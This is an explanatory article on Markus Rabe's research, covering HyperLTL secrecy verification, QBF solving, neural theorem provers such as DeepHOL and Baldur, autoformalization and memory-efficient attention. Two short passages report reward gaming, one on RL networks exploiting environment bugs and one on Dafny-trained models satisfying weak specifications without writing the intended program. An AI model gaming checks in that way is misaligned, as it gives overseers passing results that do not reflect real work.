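# Markus N. Rabe: from formal verification to AI mathematics research

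## Who is Markus Rabe, and what did he contribute to formal verification?

Markus N. Rabe is a computer scientist who began in formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement, and later moved to neural networks that do mathematics and write code. He trained at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, where his old staff page, *Markus N. Rabe*, lists him as a student teaching assistant from the winter of 2006. Bernd Finkbeiner supervised his doctoral thesis, *A Temporal Logic Approach to Information-flow Control* (2016), which Rabe defended on 28 January that year. By then he had begun to work with Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley. The page *Markus N. Rabe* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a joint paper from October 2015, and Rabe's papers carry a Berkeley address from 2016. From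 2019 he published with Christian Szegedy and others at Google on neural theorem proving. He then went to Augment Code, which makes AI tools for programmers. The page *Dr. Markus N. Rabe* from his former research group at Saarland, the Chair for Verification and Synthesis of Reactive Systems, lists him as "Now at Anthropic" in a copy stored in July 2026.

### Two ways to prove a system correct

Testing tries some inputs. Verification has to cover all of them, and there are two main ways to go about it.

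Model checking is the automatic method, in which an algorithm decides whether every behaviour of a system satisfies a logical formula. It treats the system as a graph, with a node for each state the system can be in and an arrow for each step it can take. To check that a variable x always stays above 5, the algorithm searches for a path from the initial state to a state where x is 5 or less. If it finds one, the path shows how the property fails. If it establishes that no such path exists, the property holds. The formulas come from temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time using operators such as "always" and "eventually". The standard version, linear-time temporal logic (LTL), can express, for instance, that a reply eventually follows every request. Thirty one-bit variables already give more than a billion states, so much of the field's effort has gone into searching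 these graphs without listing every state.

The other way uses a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, HOL Light or Lean in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks each step. A tactic is a command that carries out one such step, such as splitting the proof into cases or rewriting with a known equation. Proof assistants can handle mathematics far beyond the reach of model checking, but somebody has to find the proof. Nearly all of Rabe's early work was on automatic methods. One exception foreshadowed his work at Google. In 2014 he, Peter Lammich and Andrei Popescu published a formal development of one of his own logics in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library for Isabelle.

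### Why a secret takes two runs

At Saarland, Rabe focused on secrecy requirements. He opened his thesis with two famous security holes. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let strangers read web servers' memory from March 2012 to April 2014. Shellshock, which had been in the Bash command interpreter since 1992, let attackers run commands on servers. Both were simple programming mistakes in publicly readable code. Their mechanisms were unrelated, so the defences that would have prevented Heartbleed would not have helped against Shellshock, and there are hundreds of known types of vulnerability. Rabe therefore wanted requirements that mention only what an attacker can observe, regardless of the mechanism. For secrecy, the requirement is that public outputs must not depend on secret inputs, an idea that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had stated in 1982 under the name noninterference.

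Ordinary temporal logic cannot express the requirement that a program keep a secret. Suppose a program has one secret bit h and one public output bit l. A program that always outputs 0 keeps the secret, as does one that always outputs 1. Together, these two safe programs have four runs, one for each combination of h and l. A program satisfies an LTL formula when each of its runs, taken alone, satisfies it, so a formula that holds for both safe programs must hold for all four runs. It must then also hold for the program that copies h into l, because that program's two runs are among the four. The leak can be detected only by comparing runs.

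A richer temporal logic, CTL\*, has quantifiers over runs ("along every path", "along some path"), but using two of them does not express "for every pair of runs". *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), by Clarkson, Finkbeiner, Rabe and three others, explains that the second quantifier pushes the first run out of scope, so the rest of the formula can refer only to the second.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider had coined the word "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements that relate several runs. What the 2014 paper added was a temporal logic for them, HyperLTL, built on a simple repair: give each run a name, and attach a name to every basic statement so that it is clear which run the statement is about. In this logic Clarkson and colleagues wrote a requirement called observational determinism as

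$$\forall \pi.\ \forall \pi'.\quad \pi[0] =_{L,\mathrm{in}} \pi'[0] \;\rightarrow\; \pi =_{L,\mathrm{out}} \pi'$$

Here π and π′ are two runs, and L marks the public ("low-security") variables. The formula means that any two runs that start with the same public inputs have the same public outputs at every step.

Consider two programs, again with a secret bit h and a public output l:

- Program A: `if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 0`
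- Program B: `if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 1`

Neither program has a public input, so any two runs trivially agree on the public inputs, and the formula requires their outputs to be equal. Program A outputs 1 when h is 0 and 0 when h is 1. Those two runs violate the formula, and anyone who sees l can work out h, although no line of the program copies h anywhere. Program B outputs 1 in both cases and satisfies the formula. Program B also shows how HyperLTL differs from an older approach, the security type system, which labels variables as secret or public and follows the labels through the code. A typical security type system rejects Program B along with Program A, because B assigns to a public variable inside a branch that depends on the secret. HyperLTL is about what the program does, so it classifies both programs correctly.

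The guarantee covers only what the model counts as observable. Clarkson and colleagues gave the example of a loop that counts h down to zero and outputs nothing. It satisfies observational determinism, yet an attacker can learn h by timing it. Some programs also have to reveal a little about a secret. A password checker, for example, must tell the user whether the password was right. HyperLTL can allow this with one extra condition on the left of the arrow, so that the formula compares only runs that agree on whether the password was correct. This flexibility was HyperLTL's main advantage over earlier enforcement methods, which each suited one secrecy policy and had to be redesigned and proved sound again after even a small change to the policy.

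The same paper introduced a second logic, HyperCTL\*. In HyperLTL, all quantifiers stand at the front of the formula, so the runs are compared from the start. HyperCTL\* also allows quantifiers later in the formula, so it can compare runs that share a past and then diverge. This suits secrets created while the program is running.

### Running copies side by side

A logic is of limited use to engineers without a program that can check systems against it. In 2014, Clarkson and colleagues described a prototype that verified systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds, but they acknowledged that it did not scale to a thousand states. A year later, Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez checked real hardware designs in *Algorithms for Model Checking HyperLTL and HyperCTL*.

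Their method builds on an existing technique called self-composition. To check observational determinism for a circuit, self-composition combines two copies of it. Both copies receive the same public inputs, but their secret inputs can vary freely, and a small monitor raises an alarm if their public outputs ever differ. Each run of the combined circuit represents a pair of runs of the original, so an ordinary model checker, which checks single runs, can check a property of pairs. Finkbeiner and colleagues automated the construction for every formula whose quantifiers are all of one kind. They proved that the number of memory bits in the new circuit is at most the total in the copies plus the length of the formula. They then checked the new circuit with ABC, an existing hardware model checker, which let them benefit from decades of engineering by others.

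Mixed quantifiers are much harder. Some secrecy policies have the form "for every run there exists another run": whatever happens, there is a run with dummy values in place of the secrets that looks the same from outside. Two copies side by side do not settle this, because the second run must be chosen to fit the first. The general algorithm builds an automaton that accepts every run with a suitable partner, then complements it to look for a run without one, and complementing can make the automaton exponentially larger. Each further switch between "for all" and "there exists" adds another exponential. Rabe measured the memory needed by a tower of exponentials,

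$$g(0,n) = n, \qquad g(k,n) = 2^{\,g(k-1,n)},$$

where n is the length of the formula and k the number of switches. For n = 10 the tower gives 10 with no switch and 1,024 with one. With two it gives a number of 309 digits. Measured by the size of the system instead, the tower is one level lower. Rabe also proved a matching lower bound, so no cleverer algorithm can avoid the tower in general. In practice this is less bad than it sounds, since observational determinism and many other secrecy policies need no switch at all, and for those the memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

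Finkbeiner and colleagues tried the tool on three kinds of hardware, starting with a controller for I2C, a common standard for connecting chips. I2C has no security features, but designers had used it in security-critical devices such as German health insurance cards, and attackers had exploited that. The tool confirmed that no information flows from the controller's inputs to the bus while the write signal is off. It also showed that information can affect the bus after an arbitrarily long delay, which suggests that the chip may retain received information indefinitely.

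The second was the Bakery protocol, in which processes draw numbered tickets to take turns at a shared resource. The researchers checked it for fairness, meaning that if two processes swap roles in one run, their outcomes should swap too. The check failed, and the first counterexample revealed an unexpected behavior in which process 0 moved when the scheduler selected a process that does not exist. With that case excluded, equal tickets still broke the symmetry. The researchers added an input to settle ties evenhandedly, then found another asymmetry, a delay caused by the order in which the circuit compared process numbers. After they compressed the comparison into a single step, the property held, and with a reformulated property they verified the protocol for up to seven processes.

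The third study concerns error-correcting codes rather than security or fairness. Such a code works only if any two different messages produce code words that differ in enough places, which is a property of pairs of runs. The team proved that for an encoder that turns 4 bits into 7, any two different code words differ in at least three bits. In the process, they discovered that the encoder's reset signal worked the opposite way from its documented behavior.

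The paper's most prominent result is a check on an Ethernet component with 21,093 latches (one-bit memory cells). The tool found a violation in about six seconds with the fastest of three search engines, while another engine ran out of time. A violation requires only one bad pair of runs, whereas a proof has to exclude every such pair. The largest design for which the tool completed a proof was the I2C controller, with 254 latches. That was still an advance on the previous year, when the limit had been ten states.

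### What others found later

Model checking determines whether a given system meets a formula. Satisfiability is the question of whether *any* system could, which matters to an engineer who wants to know whether a specification contradicts itself. Finkbeiner and Christopher Hahn showed in 2016 that no algorithm decides this for HyperLTL. In *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* (2025), Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues then determined its exact degree of undecidability. The halting problem is also undecidable, but if a program halts, one can confirm it by running the program long enough. No procedure can confirm every satisfiable HyperLTL formula. The problem is at the level $\Sigma^1_1$, above everything definable by quantifying over whole numbers alone. Satisfiability for HyperCTL\* is harder still, at $\Sigma^2_1$; Rabe had already shown in his thesis that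 it was at $\Sigma^1_1$ or above.

This does not affect the model checking results, and satisfiability can still be decided in some useful cases. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023), a survey of the field, explains that satisfiability is decidable when all "there exists" quantifiers come before all "for all" quantifiers. That is enough to check whether one secrecy policy of the simple kind implies another. According to the survey, HyperLTL, the 2014 logic, is now the common language for tools that check systems, monitor them while they run or construct them from a specification. Newer methods handle mixed quantifiers by treating the choice of the second run as a game or by avoiding the computationally demanding complement. In 2023, many of the algorithms still handled only finite-state hardware. Software with unbounded data remained difficult, and Finkbeiner saw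 no single specification language yet for privacy, explainability and fairness.

### Solving "for all, there exists"

One of the newer methods in the survey unrolls a system for a fixed number of steps and turns the question into a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), a true/false formula whose variables are bound by "for all" and "there exists". Solving QBFs was Rabe's other main subject before he went to Google. The simplest interesting case, 2QBF, has the form "for all x there exists y such that φ(x, y)". Proving it true requires a Skolem function, which computes a suitable y from each x. If x stands for a circuit's inputs, y for its outputs and φ for the specification, then the Skolem function is a working circuit. This is why people who want to generate programs automatically care about QBF.

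*Incremental Determinization* (Rabe and Seshia, 2016) begins with a formula stating that for every 32-bit number x there is a 32-bit number y equal to x. This is obviously true, yet the leading solvers DepQBF, RAReQS and Qesto could not prove it in reasonable time unless a separate program simplified the formula first.

The reason is easiest to see in solvers that guess and check. Such a solver picks an x, finds a y that works for it, and then looks for an x for which none of the y values found so far works. In many problems one y works for many x values, so the loop ends quickly, but here each y works for exactly one x. A solver that learns nothing more general from each round therefore has to go through all $2^{32}$ cases, about 4.3 billion.

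Incremental determinization works one bit at a time and never enumerates the numbers. For each bit, the formula contains two clauses, $(\neg x_i \lor y_i)$ and $(x_i \lor \neg y_i)$. The first forces $y_i$ to be true when $x_i$ is true, and the second forces $y_i$ to be false when $x_i$ is false. The clauses fix $y_i$ in every case and never contradict each other, so the solver records the Skolem function $y_i = x_i$. After 32 such steps, it has y = x.

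The clauses usually leave some variables undetermined. The algorithm then picks one and adds clauses that determine it, for instance "true unless some clause forces it to be false". This choice can lead to a conflict, where for some x the clauses force a variable to be both true and false. The solver then combines the conflicting clauses into a new one, undoes some of its choices and continues. Rabe and Seshia took this pattern of propagating, deciding and learning from conflicts from programs that solve ordinary Boolean formulas, and applied it to whole functions instead of single values.

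A small example of theirs shows how a formula fails. Three clauses force $y_1$ to equal "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Two others are $(\neg x_1 \lor \neg y_2)$ and $(\neg y_1 \lor y_2)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, then $y_1$ is true, so the first of these two clauses requires $y_2$ to be false and the second requires it to be true. Combining the clauses yields $(\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$, which contains no y. No choice of y can therefore satisfy it when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, so the formula is false.

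However, at each step an ordinary Boolean solver must check whether the clauses determine the variable for every x. This check is hard, but it is an easier kind of problem than 2QBF as a whole. Rabe and Seshia reported that their algorithm solved more problems than the best existing solvers, in less time and with smaller certificates.

The solver built on this algorithm is CADET. Rabe had already written another solver, CAQE, with Leander Tentrup of Saarland, and they presented it in 2015. CAQE uses guess-and-check and handles formulas with any number of quantifier switches. It is also "certifying", meaning that it outputs evidence for its answer that a separate program can check. Neither approach clearly won the public QBF competitions. In *Understanding and Extending Incremental Determinization for 2QBF* (2018), Rabe, Tentrup and colleagues wrote that which of the two did better still varied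 a lot between sets of problems, and that a third family of solvers, which expands the "for all" variables, beat both on a few. To combine the methods, they rewrote incremental determinization as a short list of inference rules, then added one extension that brings in guess-and-check reasoning and another that splits a problem into cases. Both extensions made the solver significantly faster than the plain algorithm.

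A solver of this kind must repeatedly choose which variable to settle next, and people had always written the rules for that choice by hand. In July 2018, Rabe, Gil Lederman and Seshia posted a paper on learning such rules by reinforcement learning. It was Rabe's first listed work to combine automated reasoning with neural networks.

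## How did he and his colleagues at Google teach neural networks to prove theorems?

Rabe's move from solvers to neural networks began with CADET, his QBF solver. CADET chooses its next variable using VSIDS, a handwritten rule that favors the variable that has appeared most often in recent conflicts. In *Learning Heuristics for Quantified Boolean Formulas through Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Lederman, Rabe and colleagues let a small neural network choose instead. Lederman and Edward Lee worked at Berkeley with Seshia, and Rabe had moved to Google by the final version.

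The network receives the formula as a graph, with a node for each clause and each literal (a variable or its negation) and a line connecting each literal to the clauses it occurs in. The variables have no names, so the network can apply what it learned on one formula to another of any size. The training reward was 1 point for solving a formula, minus 0.0001 for each decision, which favored short solutions.

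On 200 test formulas of the kind it had trained on, the learned rule solved 120 within an hour each, while VSIDS solved 110. With a limit of ten seconds, VSIDS solved more, because running the network cut decisions per second at least tenfold. The learned rule also transferred poorly to formulas from the QBF competition, where it solved 111 and VSIDS solved 125. Lederman and colleagues did avoid a common problem in reinforcement learning, where networks often earn rewards by exploiting bugs in their environment. CADET outputs a proof that a separate program can check, so the network could not earn rewards by exploiting a faulty solver.

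Rabe also kept working with Finkbeiner's group in Saarbrücken, on whether a network could do without the solver. Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, trained transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, to read an LTL formula and write down a run that satisfies it. For "from the third step on, *a* always holds", a correct answer allows anything in the first two steps and then repeats *a* forever. The team used spot, a conventional LTL tool, to generate about 1.7 million formulas with solutions. The transformer correctly answered 96.8% of the formulas it had not seen. Many of its answers differed from spot's, which suggests that it had learned what the formulas mean and was not just imitating spot. On formulas that spot had failed to solve within a minute, 83% of the transformer's answers were correct. Wrong answers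 do little harm here, since checking a run against a formula is much easier than finding one.

### DeepHOL, step by step

At Google, Rabe worked with Christian Szegedy in N2Formal, a research group on AI for mathematics. His other Google co-authors on the papers below were Kshitij Bansal, Sarah Loos, Stewart Wilcox, Dennis Lee, Yuhuai Wu and Charles Staats. *HOList* (Bansal, Loos et al., 2019) connected the proof assistant HOL Light to machine learning software and turned HOL Light's library into a public benchmark of 29,462 theorems. The library covers a lot of basic mathematics and includes the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, a proof that took over 20 person-years. The paper lists its five authors alphabetically, without describing their individual contributions.

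Proofs in HOL Light work backwards from the statement to prove, called the goal. The user applies a tactic that replaces the goal with simpler subgoals. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019), illustrates this with the statement that x + 0 = x for every whole number x. One tactic, given the induction theorem as its premise, replaces this goal with two subgoals: 0 + 0 = 0, and the claim that if x + 0 = x, then (x + 1) + 0 = x + 1. An arithmetic tactic proves both, which completes the proof. Choosing a tactic is easier than choosing a premise, because there are only a few dozen tactics, while around 10,000 theorems could serve as the premise at a typical step.

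DeepHOL, the prover that came with HOList, makes these choices as follows:

1. A neural network turns the goal, a string of about 500 symbols on average, into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
2. From this summary, the network ranks 41 tactics.
3. A second network summarizes each available theorem in the same way. A third scores how useful each theorem looks for the current goal, and the prover passes the top scorers to the tactic as premises.
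4. HOL Light tries the highest-ranked tactics and returns either new subgoals or an error. DeepHOL works through the open subgoals level by level until some set of tactics has closed them all. If two tactics lead to the same subgoal, it stores that subgoal only once, since otherwise it could rewrite a term back and forth indefinitely.
5. A checker converts the finished proof into code that has to pass through HOL Light's trusted core of about 400 lines. A bug in the search can cost DeepHOL a proof, but it cannot get a false theorem past the core.

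The networks first learned to imitate human proofs. Then DeepHOL attempted 2,000 random theorems per round, and its successful proofs became new training examples. Before training on a proof, the software tried removing each premise in turn and left it out if the step still worked. It kept the discarded premises as examples of premises not to choose.

HOL Light's built-in automatic prover could prove 6.1% of the 3,225 validation theorems, which DeepHOL had not trained on. DeepHOL proved 32.65% when trained by imitation alone and 38.9% with reinforcement learning. It also proved 752 of 2,000 sampled lemmas from the Kepler proof.

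### Learning without human proofs

A system that explores new mathematics has no human proofs to imitate. When Bansal and colleagues removed human proofs from the training data, the prover stopped improving almost immediately, and its success rate ended at 7.0%. An untrained network rarely picks a useful premise, so it finds few proofs and has little to learn from.

Their remedy was to add premises that resemble the goal. To measure resemblance, they borrowed a method from search engines, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. If a symbol occurs in $n_i$ of the library's $N$ theorems, its weight is

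$$\log\left(\frac{N}{n_i}\right).$$

An equals sign gets almost no weight because it appears almost everywhere, while a symbol for a particular kind of matrix gets a lot. The method scores a theorem by how much of this weight it shares with the goal, adjusted for length. These guesses are crude, but HOL Light's tactics can still work with some useless premises. One of the main tactics still succeeded 87% of the time with eight random extra premises, but only 6% with 32. The software then removed the useless premises before training, so the network learned only from those that had mattered.

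| Training method | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| No human proofs, no added premises | 7.0% |
| No human proofs, with added premises | 56.3% |
| Human proofs and reinforcement learning, with added premises | 59.9% |

All four results in the table come from a newer type of network that processes formulas as graphs, which accounts for much of the improvement over the original DeepHOL. Practice with a proof checker gave better results than imitation, and adding human proofs to the practice improved the result by less than four points. One such training run took more than 25 years of processor time, spread over about 2,000 processors for five days. The prover still needed people to write the 10,214 theorem statements it practiced on.

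### Filling in hidden formulas

Language models learn from raw text by predicting missing words. In *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training* (2020), Rabe, Lee and colleagues adapted this idea to formulas. A formula has a tree structure. In a + x = a + y, for example, a + x is a complete part, while "x = a" is only a stretch of symbols. Skip-tree training hides one complete part and trains a transformer to restore it. It also hides other parts that the model does not have to restore, which makes the task harder. Rabe and colleagues generated up to 100 exercises from each of about 360,000 statements, for a total of nearly 26 million.

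They then tested the model on tasks for which it had no special training. One was to supply a theorem's missing assumption, as in

$$?\;\Rightarrow\; a + x = a + y,$$

where the expected answer is x = y. The exact answer was among the model's eight best guesses in about 41% of cases. A similar model that had trained on arbitrary stretches of symbols managed 3% at best, mostly because it did not know where an expression should end. The skip-tree model also restored missing types (whether a symbol stands for a number, a set or a function, for example) in 96% of cases. Its mistakes could be close. Asked when $x^n = 1$ for whole numbers, it offered "x = 1 or n = 1", while the right answer is "x = 1 or n = 0".

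Exact matching undercounts correct guesses, since y = x would also be a correct assumption in the example above. Rabe and colleagues therefore had DeepHOL try to prove the model's other guesses. About a quarter of all its guesses at missing assumptions were both provable and new. Some of these were worthless, because anything follows from a false assumption and the model could guess "False". To find the useful ones, the team added the proved guesses to the library and counted how often DeepHOL used them. One of the most used, at 1,728 times, was that b = a + c implies a = b − c for vectors. People had proved this many times inside longer proofs, but had never added it to the library as its own theorem.

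### Translating English into Isabelle

Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language. A program that could translate it into a language a proof assistant can check, a task called autoformalization, would give provers far more statements to practice on. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could do this without being trained for the task. Yuhuai Wu was the contact author, and Rabe was the fourth of seven authors. They tested OpenAI's Codex and three sizes of Google's PaLM, with 8, 64 and 540 billion parameters. The prompt contained a few English problems with their Isabelle versions, then a new problem and a request to translate it. For problems that ask for a number, the researchers added the answer to the English text so that there was a statement to prove.

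One test was a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad: prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex translated it perfectly:

| Meaning | Isabelle |
|---|---|
| f maps non-negative integers to non-negative integers | `fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"` |
| f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n | `assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"` |
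| no such f exists | `shows False` |

Producing the last line takes some understanding, because the English problem is to show that no such function exists, and Codex restated this as a proof by contradiction, which assumes that there is one and derives a falsehood. Codex could have seen very little Isabelle in training. The Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest Isabelle libraries, would make up less than 0.18% of its training data. Wu and colleagues searched the web for the translations in their case studies and found no copies.

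They then had Codex translate 150 random competition problems in algebra and number theory, with ten worked examples in the prompt, and checked the results by hand. Codex translated 38 (25.3%) perfectly. The most common fault, in 46 translations, was failing to match an ordinary concept to Isabelle's version of it. For example, Codex wrote the factorial of n as `!n` instead of Isabelle's `fact n`. In 35 cases it misapplied functions, and in 26 it left out an assumption or added an inconsistent one. Only 20 translations had syntax or type errors.

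Isabelle's own checks therefore catch only some of the mistakes. In a larger run, 3,363 of 3,908 translations (86%) were syntactically valid, far more than the share that was perfect in the hand-checked sample. Isabelle can check whether a statement is well formed and whether a proof establishes it, but it has no access to the English original. In another test problem, girls who line up in rows of eight leave seven over, and the task is to find how many are left over in rows of four. The correct translation assumes `n mod 8 = 7` and concludes `n mod 4 = 3`. If a model mistakenly wrote `n mod 8 = 8`, the assumption would be impossible, because no number leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 8, and any conclusion would follow from it. Isabelle would then accept a proof that three girls are left over, but also a proof that two are.

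Such mistakes matter less for training a prover, because it can still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement. Wu and colleagues gave the 3,363 valid translations to Thor, an existing neural prover for Isabelle. Thor proved 782 of them and, after training on those proofs, proved 1,011. On the test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems formalized by hand, its score rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round of training and 35.2% after two. The previous record was 29.6%.

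These figures are now out of date. *LeanFlow* (2026) classes the 2022 experiment as early work on single theorems, and today's systems translate whole books, including the proofs, mostly into Lean. In *AutoformBot* (2026), Rammal, Patel and colleagues used thousands of AI agents to turn 26 textbooks into a library of over 45,000 definitions and theorems. Other coding agents have formalized hundreds of pages in days, according to *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026). *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system for formalizing research papers, tested on 20 of them, and mentions a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released.

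Translating a statement into formal language can still change its meaning, but there are now better ways to deal with this. Theo, the system in *Beyond the Library* (2026), translates its Lean statements back into English and compares them with the original. Wu and colleagues had noticed that this direction is easier. Codex gave a more or less correct English version of 29 out of 38 Isabelle statements, though they judged these more leniently. Theo has formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, exposing a gap in a published proof in the process. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) provides a benchmark in which AI judges and human auditors grade whether a Lean statement means the same as its English source.

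### Whole proofs at once

DeepHOL and Thor build a proof one step at a time and consult the proof assistant after each step. *Baldur* (2023), which Rabe wrote with Emily First, Talia Ringer and Yuriy Brun, asks a language model for the entire proof at once. It was intended for software verification, where writing proofs often takes too much work to be practical. For example, the correctness proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, is more than three times as long as the compiler itself.

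Baldur is a version of Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics, with further training on Isabelle proofs. It reads a theorem and writes up to 64 candidate proofs, and the theorem counts as proved if Isabelle accepts any of them. One example concerns a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The theorem says that applying f to a sum gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and uses induction for the finite ones, which takes more than a dozen lines. Baldur found an induction rule that covers both cases and needed two lines:

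`by (induct A rule: infinite_finite_induct)`
`(simp_all add: assms)`

When Isabelle rejects a proof, it returns an error message. In another attempt at the same theorem, Baldur started an induction without separating the two cases, and the error message stated that Isabelle could not determine which induction rule to use. First and Ringer trained a second model to take the theorem, the failed proof and the error message and write a new proof. With the same total number of attempts, this raised the success rate from 34.8% to 36.3%. A repair model that was not given the error messages did no better than trying again.

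The test set had 6,336 theorems. The smaller Baldur model, with 8 billion parameters, proved 40.7% of them when given only the statement and 47.5% when also given the preceding lines of the file. The larger model, with 62 billion parameters, proved 47.9%. Thor proved 57.0% with the help of Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that searches the library for facts that prove a goal. Baldur and Thor each proved some theorems that the other didn't, and together they proved 65.7%.

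Baldur had some advantages in testing that it would lack on a new project. The test theorems were selected at random, so the training data could include other theorems from the same file, sometimes with nearly identical proofs. First and Ringer examined five theorems that Baldur could prove only when given the preceding lines of the file, and in three cases it had adapted a proof from those lines. They also warned that Minerva's original training data might have contained some of the test proofs.

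Reading an error message and trying again has since become a standard technique for AI provers (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). In 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems. Progress was faster in 2026. In March, the best model wrote valid Lean proofs for 33.5% of the graduate-level problems in *FormalProofBench*. By late October, four models had a perfect score on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which also tests formally verified proofs.

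Verified software has been harder, partly because a program needs a specification as well as a proof. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language that checks code against a formal specification. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from models exploiting weak specifications, which they could satisfy without writing the intended program. Mistranslation causes the same problem, because a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their work using Dafny's feedback. On the remaining tasks, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

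## What did he do to make language models faster, at Google and at Augment Code?

A proof can rely on a lemma from thousands of lines earlier, and a line of code can call a function from another file. A language model that cannot take in that much text has to predict what comes next without seeing the lemma or function. At Google, Rabe worked on two ways to let transformers handle longer texts, one of them a forerunner of FlashAttention, a well-known method for speeding up transformers. At Augment Code, he worked on making language models answer programmers' requests quickly, even when each request includes a lot of code.

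### Attention without the big table

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, attention compares its query q with every key $k_i$, which gives a score $s_i$ for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then averages the values $v_i$ using those weights:

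$$s_i = q \cdot k_i, \qquad \text{attention} = \sum_i v_i\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every token has its own query, so a text of n tokens has n² scores. The usual method stores all of them in a table before it computes the weights. For 16,384 tokens, the table has about 268 million entries and takes up a gigabyte, and a text four times as long needs sixteen times as much memory.

Many researchers had taken this cost as given and designed approximate versions of attention to avoid it. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory*, showed that exact attention doesn't need the table. All the weights have the same denominator, so the division can wait until the end:

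$$\text{attention} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

A program can therefore go through the keys one at a time and keep two running totals, the weighted sum in the numerator and the normalizer in the denominator. It can discard each score after adding it to the totals.

This simple version fails in practice, because common number formats on AI chips overflow once a score reaches about 89. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score from all the others, which shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves the result unchanged. But a program that reads one score at a time does not know the largest score in advance. Rabe and Staats's program keeps track of the largest score so far, m, and rescales both totals whenever a larger one turns up. With V for the weighted sum and S for the normalizer, each new score leads to these updates:

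$$
\begin{aligned}
m' &= \max(m, s_i)\\
V &\leftarrow V e^{m-m'} + v_i\, e^{s_i-m'}\\
S &\leftarrow S e^{m-m'} + e^{s_i-m'}\\
m &\leftarrow m'
\end{aligned}
$$

V and S start at 0 and m at minus infinity. After the last key, the answer is V/S. Suppose the scores are 100, 102 and 101, and the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 60:

| Score | Value | m | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
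| 102 | 20 | 102 | 10e⁻² + 20 ≈ 21.353 | e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.135 |
| 101 | 60 | 102 | 21.353 + 60e⁻¹ ≈ 43.426 | 1.135 + e⁻¹ ≈ 1.503 |

The result is 43.426/1.503, or about 28.9, the same as the usual method would give with unlimited precision. The program never computes $e^{100}$, which would overflow.

For one query, this takes a constant amount of memory, however long the text. For self-attention, where every token has a query, the program also needs a counter to keep its place, so memory grows with log n. (Neither bound includes the inputs and outputs.) Rabe and Staats's practical version processes the keys in chunks, because going one key at a time would waste a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. It computes V, S and m for each chunk and combines the results at the end. With chunks of √n keys there are √n results to store, so memory grows with √n.

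They measured the extra memory for a single attention operation on one of Google's TPU chips:

| Tokens | Usual method | Rabe and Staats | Time, Rabe and Staats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 64 MB | 16 MB | 0.7 ms |
| 16,384 | 1 GB | 17 MB | 11.3 ms |
| 65,536 | out of memory | 21 MB | 177 ms |
| 1,048,576 | out of memory | 256 MB | 45.2 s |

At 16,384 tokens, the memory saving was 59-fold when running a model and 32-fold when computing the derivatives needed to train one. Computing time still grew with the square of the text's length, because the program still compares every query with every key. From the third row to the last, the text becomes 16 times longer and the computation takes about 256 times as long.

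The method also did not make attention faster. At 16,384 tokens it was about 13% slower than the usual method, and about 35% slower when computing derivatives, because it discards intermediate results and has to recompute them. A small English-to-German translation model trained with each method reached nearly the same accuracy, 62.69 and 62.59, as expected, since both methods compute the same function.

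### From saving memory to saving time

Parts of the idea were older. After posting their first draft, Rabe and Staats learned that Jang and colleagues had already delayed the division in 2019 and called the method "lazy softmax". The 2019 paper used it to reduce traffic between chips and did not discuss total memory or overflow. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) had also shown how to compute the normalizer in a single pass over the scores.

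The speedup came half a year after Rabe and Staats's paper, with *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which took account of how data moves inside a graphics chip (GPU). The A100, a common GPU at the time, had at least 40 GB of main memory and only about 20 MB of on-chip memory, which was roughly ten times faster. The usual method writes the table of scores to main memory, reads it back to compute the weights, then writes those out and reads them back. FlashAttention loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into on-chip memory and does all the work on a block there. In one test, this increased the arithmetic by 13% but cut traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

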